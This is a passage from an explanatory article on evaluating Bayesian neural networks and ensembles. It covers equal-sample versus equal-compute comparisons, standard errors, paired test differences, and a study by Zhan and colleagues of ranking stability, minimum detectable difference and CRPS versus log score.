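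More papers could check whether they have sampled enough networks. Someone with 50 saved networks can score random subsets of 10, 20 and 30 without further training and see whether the score has levelled off. This estimates only how the score would change from averaging more networks from the same sampler. If the sampler has missed a region of the posterior, the score will level off at the wrong value.

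Some methods would not match the exact posterior even with infinitely many networks. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, train an ensemble in which a penalty pulls each member towards a different random draw from the prior. Its predictions come closer to an exact Bayesian reference as members are added. But assuming a Gaussian prior and likelihood for the weights, they find that the ensemble generally understates the posterior variance of the weights. For a single weight whose prior and likelihood both have a variance of 1, the exact posterior variance is 0.5, but an infinitely large ensemble would have a variance of 0.25.

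### Equal samples or equal computation

Suppose a paper compares an ensemble of five networks with a BNN that averages 50. Even if both drew their networks from the same distribution, the expected log scores in the 0.9-or-0.1 example would be −0.77 for the ensemble and −0.70 for the BNN. Readers might attribute the BNN's higher score to a better posterior when it came only from averaging more networks.

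Scoring random groups of five from the BNN's 50 networks would remove this advantage. This comparison suits someone who wants to know which method draws better networks, as does extrapolating both methods' scores to infinitely many networks. But comparing equal numbers of networks can be unfair in a different way, because some methods need more computation per network. Monte Carlo dropout gets 50 networks from one training run, while an ensemble of 50 needs 50 training runs. A user with a fixed amount of computation wants to know which method predicts best within it.

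Vadera and colleagues ran versions of their cyclical samplers with nine networks to match the training time of the same samplers without cyclical steps. The full runs took four and a half times as long. Prediction times still differed, and for software that answers millions of queries, prediction may take more computation than training. A paper should therefore report the number of networks and the computation used for training and prediction next to the score.

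### How precise a test score is

The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n independent test cases is √(a(1 − a)/n). An accuracy of 90% on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends nearly two points on either side. With 10,000 photographs, the interval extends about 0.6 points on either side.

The standard error of an average log score is the standard deviation of the individual log scores divided by √n, where n is the number of test cases. If the standard deviation is 1.0 for 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.032. The standard deviation can differ greatly between models. In the example where Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curve, two standard errors came to 0.16 for the exact posterior and 0.01 for the widest SWAG approximation on the same 10,000 test points, so the individual scores had standard deviations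 of about 8 and 0.5. The exact posterior was very confident about the wrong line, so its average score depended heavily on how many test points happened to lie far from that line.

Deshpande and colleagues compute an interval of two standard errors around each model's score, and conclude that one model is better only if its interval lies entirely above the other's. This rule is safe but wasteful, because both models face the same test cases. A blurry photograph usually gives both a poor score, and that shared difficulty says nothing about which model is better. Subtracting the scores case by case removes it:

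| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Photograph 2 | −0.40 | −0.46 | 0.06 |
| Photograph 3 (blurry) | −3.00 | −3.04 | 0.04 |
| Photograph 4 | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.008 |

Real differences are never this regular, but the gain from pairing can still be large. Suppose that on 1,000 cases each model's log scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.2/√1,000, or about 0.006, so an advantage of 0.02 is more than three standard errors. If we instead required the two models' separate intervals not to overlap, their averages would have to differ by about 0.13 before we could conclude that one model was better.

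The same applies to accuracy, where only cases on which the models disagree affect the difference. Suppose model A labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly and model B labels 915. If B is right and A wrong on 20 photographs, and the reverse is true on 5, the difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of 0.5 points. If those counts are 70 and 55, the standard error is 1.1 points and the difference could easily be due to chance. The two accuracies are the same in both situations, so researchers should publish the predictions for each case, or at least the standard error of the difference.

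These formulas all assume independent test cases. A thousand scans from 50 patients contain less information than a thousand scans from different patients, so when patients have several scans each, the evaluator should average the scores within each patient before applying the formulas. The standard error of the log score is also unreliable when a few very bad predictions dominate the average, because another test set might contain no such predictions or twice as many.

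### Rankings that depend on the training data

A large test set gives a precise score for one trained model, but it doesn't show how the method would have scored with other training data, which can matter more when datasets are small. Zhan and colleagues studied this problem by training six methods many times each: dropout, a deep ensemble, SWAG, Bayes by Backprop, an ordinary network, and conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from the errors on data held back from training.

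The experiments used one artificial dataset and four real ones, about the energy needs of buildings, the strength of concrete, the movement of a robot arm (Kin8nm) and the drag on yachts. For each training size from 30 to 500 that the dataset was large enough to allow, every method was trained on the same 50 random subsets and scored on a fixed test set.

To compare methods, they fitted a statistical model in which each CRPS is the sum of the method's long-run average, an effect of the training subset that all methods share, and random variation whose size depends on the method. The shared effect plays the same role as pairing test cases. From this model they calculated the probability that one method has a better long-run average than another. For dropout against the ensemble, the probabilities were:

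| Training points | Energy | Concrete | Yacht | Kin8nm | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | – | 0.95 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the Energy dataset, the probability that dropout is better falls from 1.000 with 50 training points to 0.019 with 200. On the Concrete dataset, the probability is 0.450 with 200 training points, so 50 repetitions were not enough to tell which method is better.

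Zhan and colleagues describe both results as instability, but they have different causes. On Energy, the probabilities are close to 1 and 0, so the evidence is strong at both sizes and the better method really does change as the data grow. A researcher who tests at 50 points and deploys at 200 will choose the wrong method, however many times they repeat the test. On Concrete, the average CRPS was 0.423 for dropout and 0.422 for the ensemble, so the methods barely differed and a user would lose little by choosing either.

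A probability near 1 or 0 doesn't mean the difference is large. With 200 points from the Energy dataset, the average CRPS was 0.095 for dropout and 0.090 for the ensemble. This gap of 0.005 is about half the standard deviation across training subsets, which was 0.010 for dropout and 0.012 for the ensemble.

### The minimum detectable difference

A researcher usually has one training set, not 50. Zhan and colleagues therefore ask how large a true difference must be for a new experiment, with one training set of a given size, to put the better method ahead 80% of the time. They call this the minimum detectable difference:

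MDD = z × √(v + σ_A² + σ_B²)

Here v is the remaining uncertainty about the difference between the two long-run averages, and σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores between repetitions. For 80%, z is 0.84. (The paper's appendix gives 1.28, which is the value for 90%, but the published results fit 0.84.)

On the artificial data with 50 training points, the minimum detectable difference between dropout and the ensemble was 0.021, and the observed difference was 0.015. A new experiment would therefore rank the two correctly only 72% of the time, even though the probability that dropout is better on average was 1.000. These probabilities differ because averaging over 50 subsets makes the random variation about seven times smaller than in a single experiment. Ranking the two correctly 80% of the time in a single experiment took at least 200 training points.

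This is a weak standard for calling a difference detectable, since a coin toss would put the better method ahead half the time. Experimenters more often ask for an 80% chance of a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level. To meet that standard, the same square root would be multiplied by 2.8 instead of 0.84, and the difference would have to be about 0.07, nearly five times the one observed.

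More training data makes the scores vary less, but slowly. Zhan and colleagues fitted a trend in which halving the standard deviation of CRPS takes about five times as much training data for dropout and 17 times as much for an ordinary network. Additional data does less to reduce the part of the variation that comes from random choices during training, such as the starting weights.

### Is CRPS the steadier score?

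The study recommends CRPS over the log score (NLL) for small datasets because CRPS varies less between subsets of the data. With 50 training points on the artificial data, the standard deviation between subsets for dropout was 0.015 for CRPS and 0.33 for NLL. The ordinary network's NLL exceeded a million at every training size until the researchers set a minimum for the predicted standard deviation.

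However, the two scores have different units, so their standard deviations are not directly comparable. For choosing between methods, what matters is the gap between them relative to the variation. The table divides the gap between dropout and the ensemble by their combined standard deviation, ignoring the effect of shared subsets:

| Training points | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 (ensemble ahead) | 0.0 |
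| 50 | 0.6 (dropout ahead) | 1.9 (dropout ahead) |
| 500 | 3.3 (dropout ahead) | 5.5 (dropout ahead) |

NLL can't separate the two methods with 30 points, but with 50 or more it separates them better than CRPS does. This is probably because the ensemble was more overconfident, and NLL penalises overconfidence more heavily than CRPS. With 50 training points, the ensemble's 90% intervals covered 58% of outcomes, compared with 69% for dropout. CRPS is safer when a few collapsed variances could dominate the average, but these results don't show that it generally needs less data to find the better method.

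### Limits of the study

The networks have two hidden layers of 64 units and the tasks are all regression, so the training set sizes at which the rankings stabilized may not apply to image classifiers. The ordinary network's intervals contained almost none of the outcomes on most of the datasets, which suggests that it overfitted. An ensemble of similar networks would also overfit to some extent, and stopping the training earlier might have changed how the ensemble compared with dropout.

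Zhan and colleagues also excluded failed runs. On the artificial data with 30 training points, SWAG produced a usable result in only 58% of runs, and its published scores cover only those. Even so, its average CRPS was 1.40, worse than dropout's 0.24. Excluding failures makes sense for studying the uncertainty estimates of a working model, but it overstates how well a method would work for someone who has only one dataset to run it on.

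The 50 subsets are not fully independent because they are drawn from the same pool. On Concrete, each subset of 500 comes from 721 points, so any two subsets share about 69% of their data on average. Fresh datasets would vary more, so the probability of 0.945 at that size looks more certain than it should. The fixed test set hides another source of variation. Every repetition uses the same 309 test cases for Concrete, 230 for Energy and only 93 for Yacht. If those 93 yachts happen to favour the ensemble, it will come out ahead in all 50 repetitions. Drawing a new test set for each repetition would have shown how much the consistency of the results depends on which cases were in the test set.
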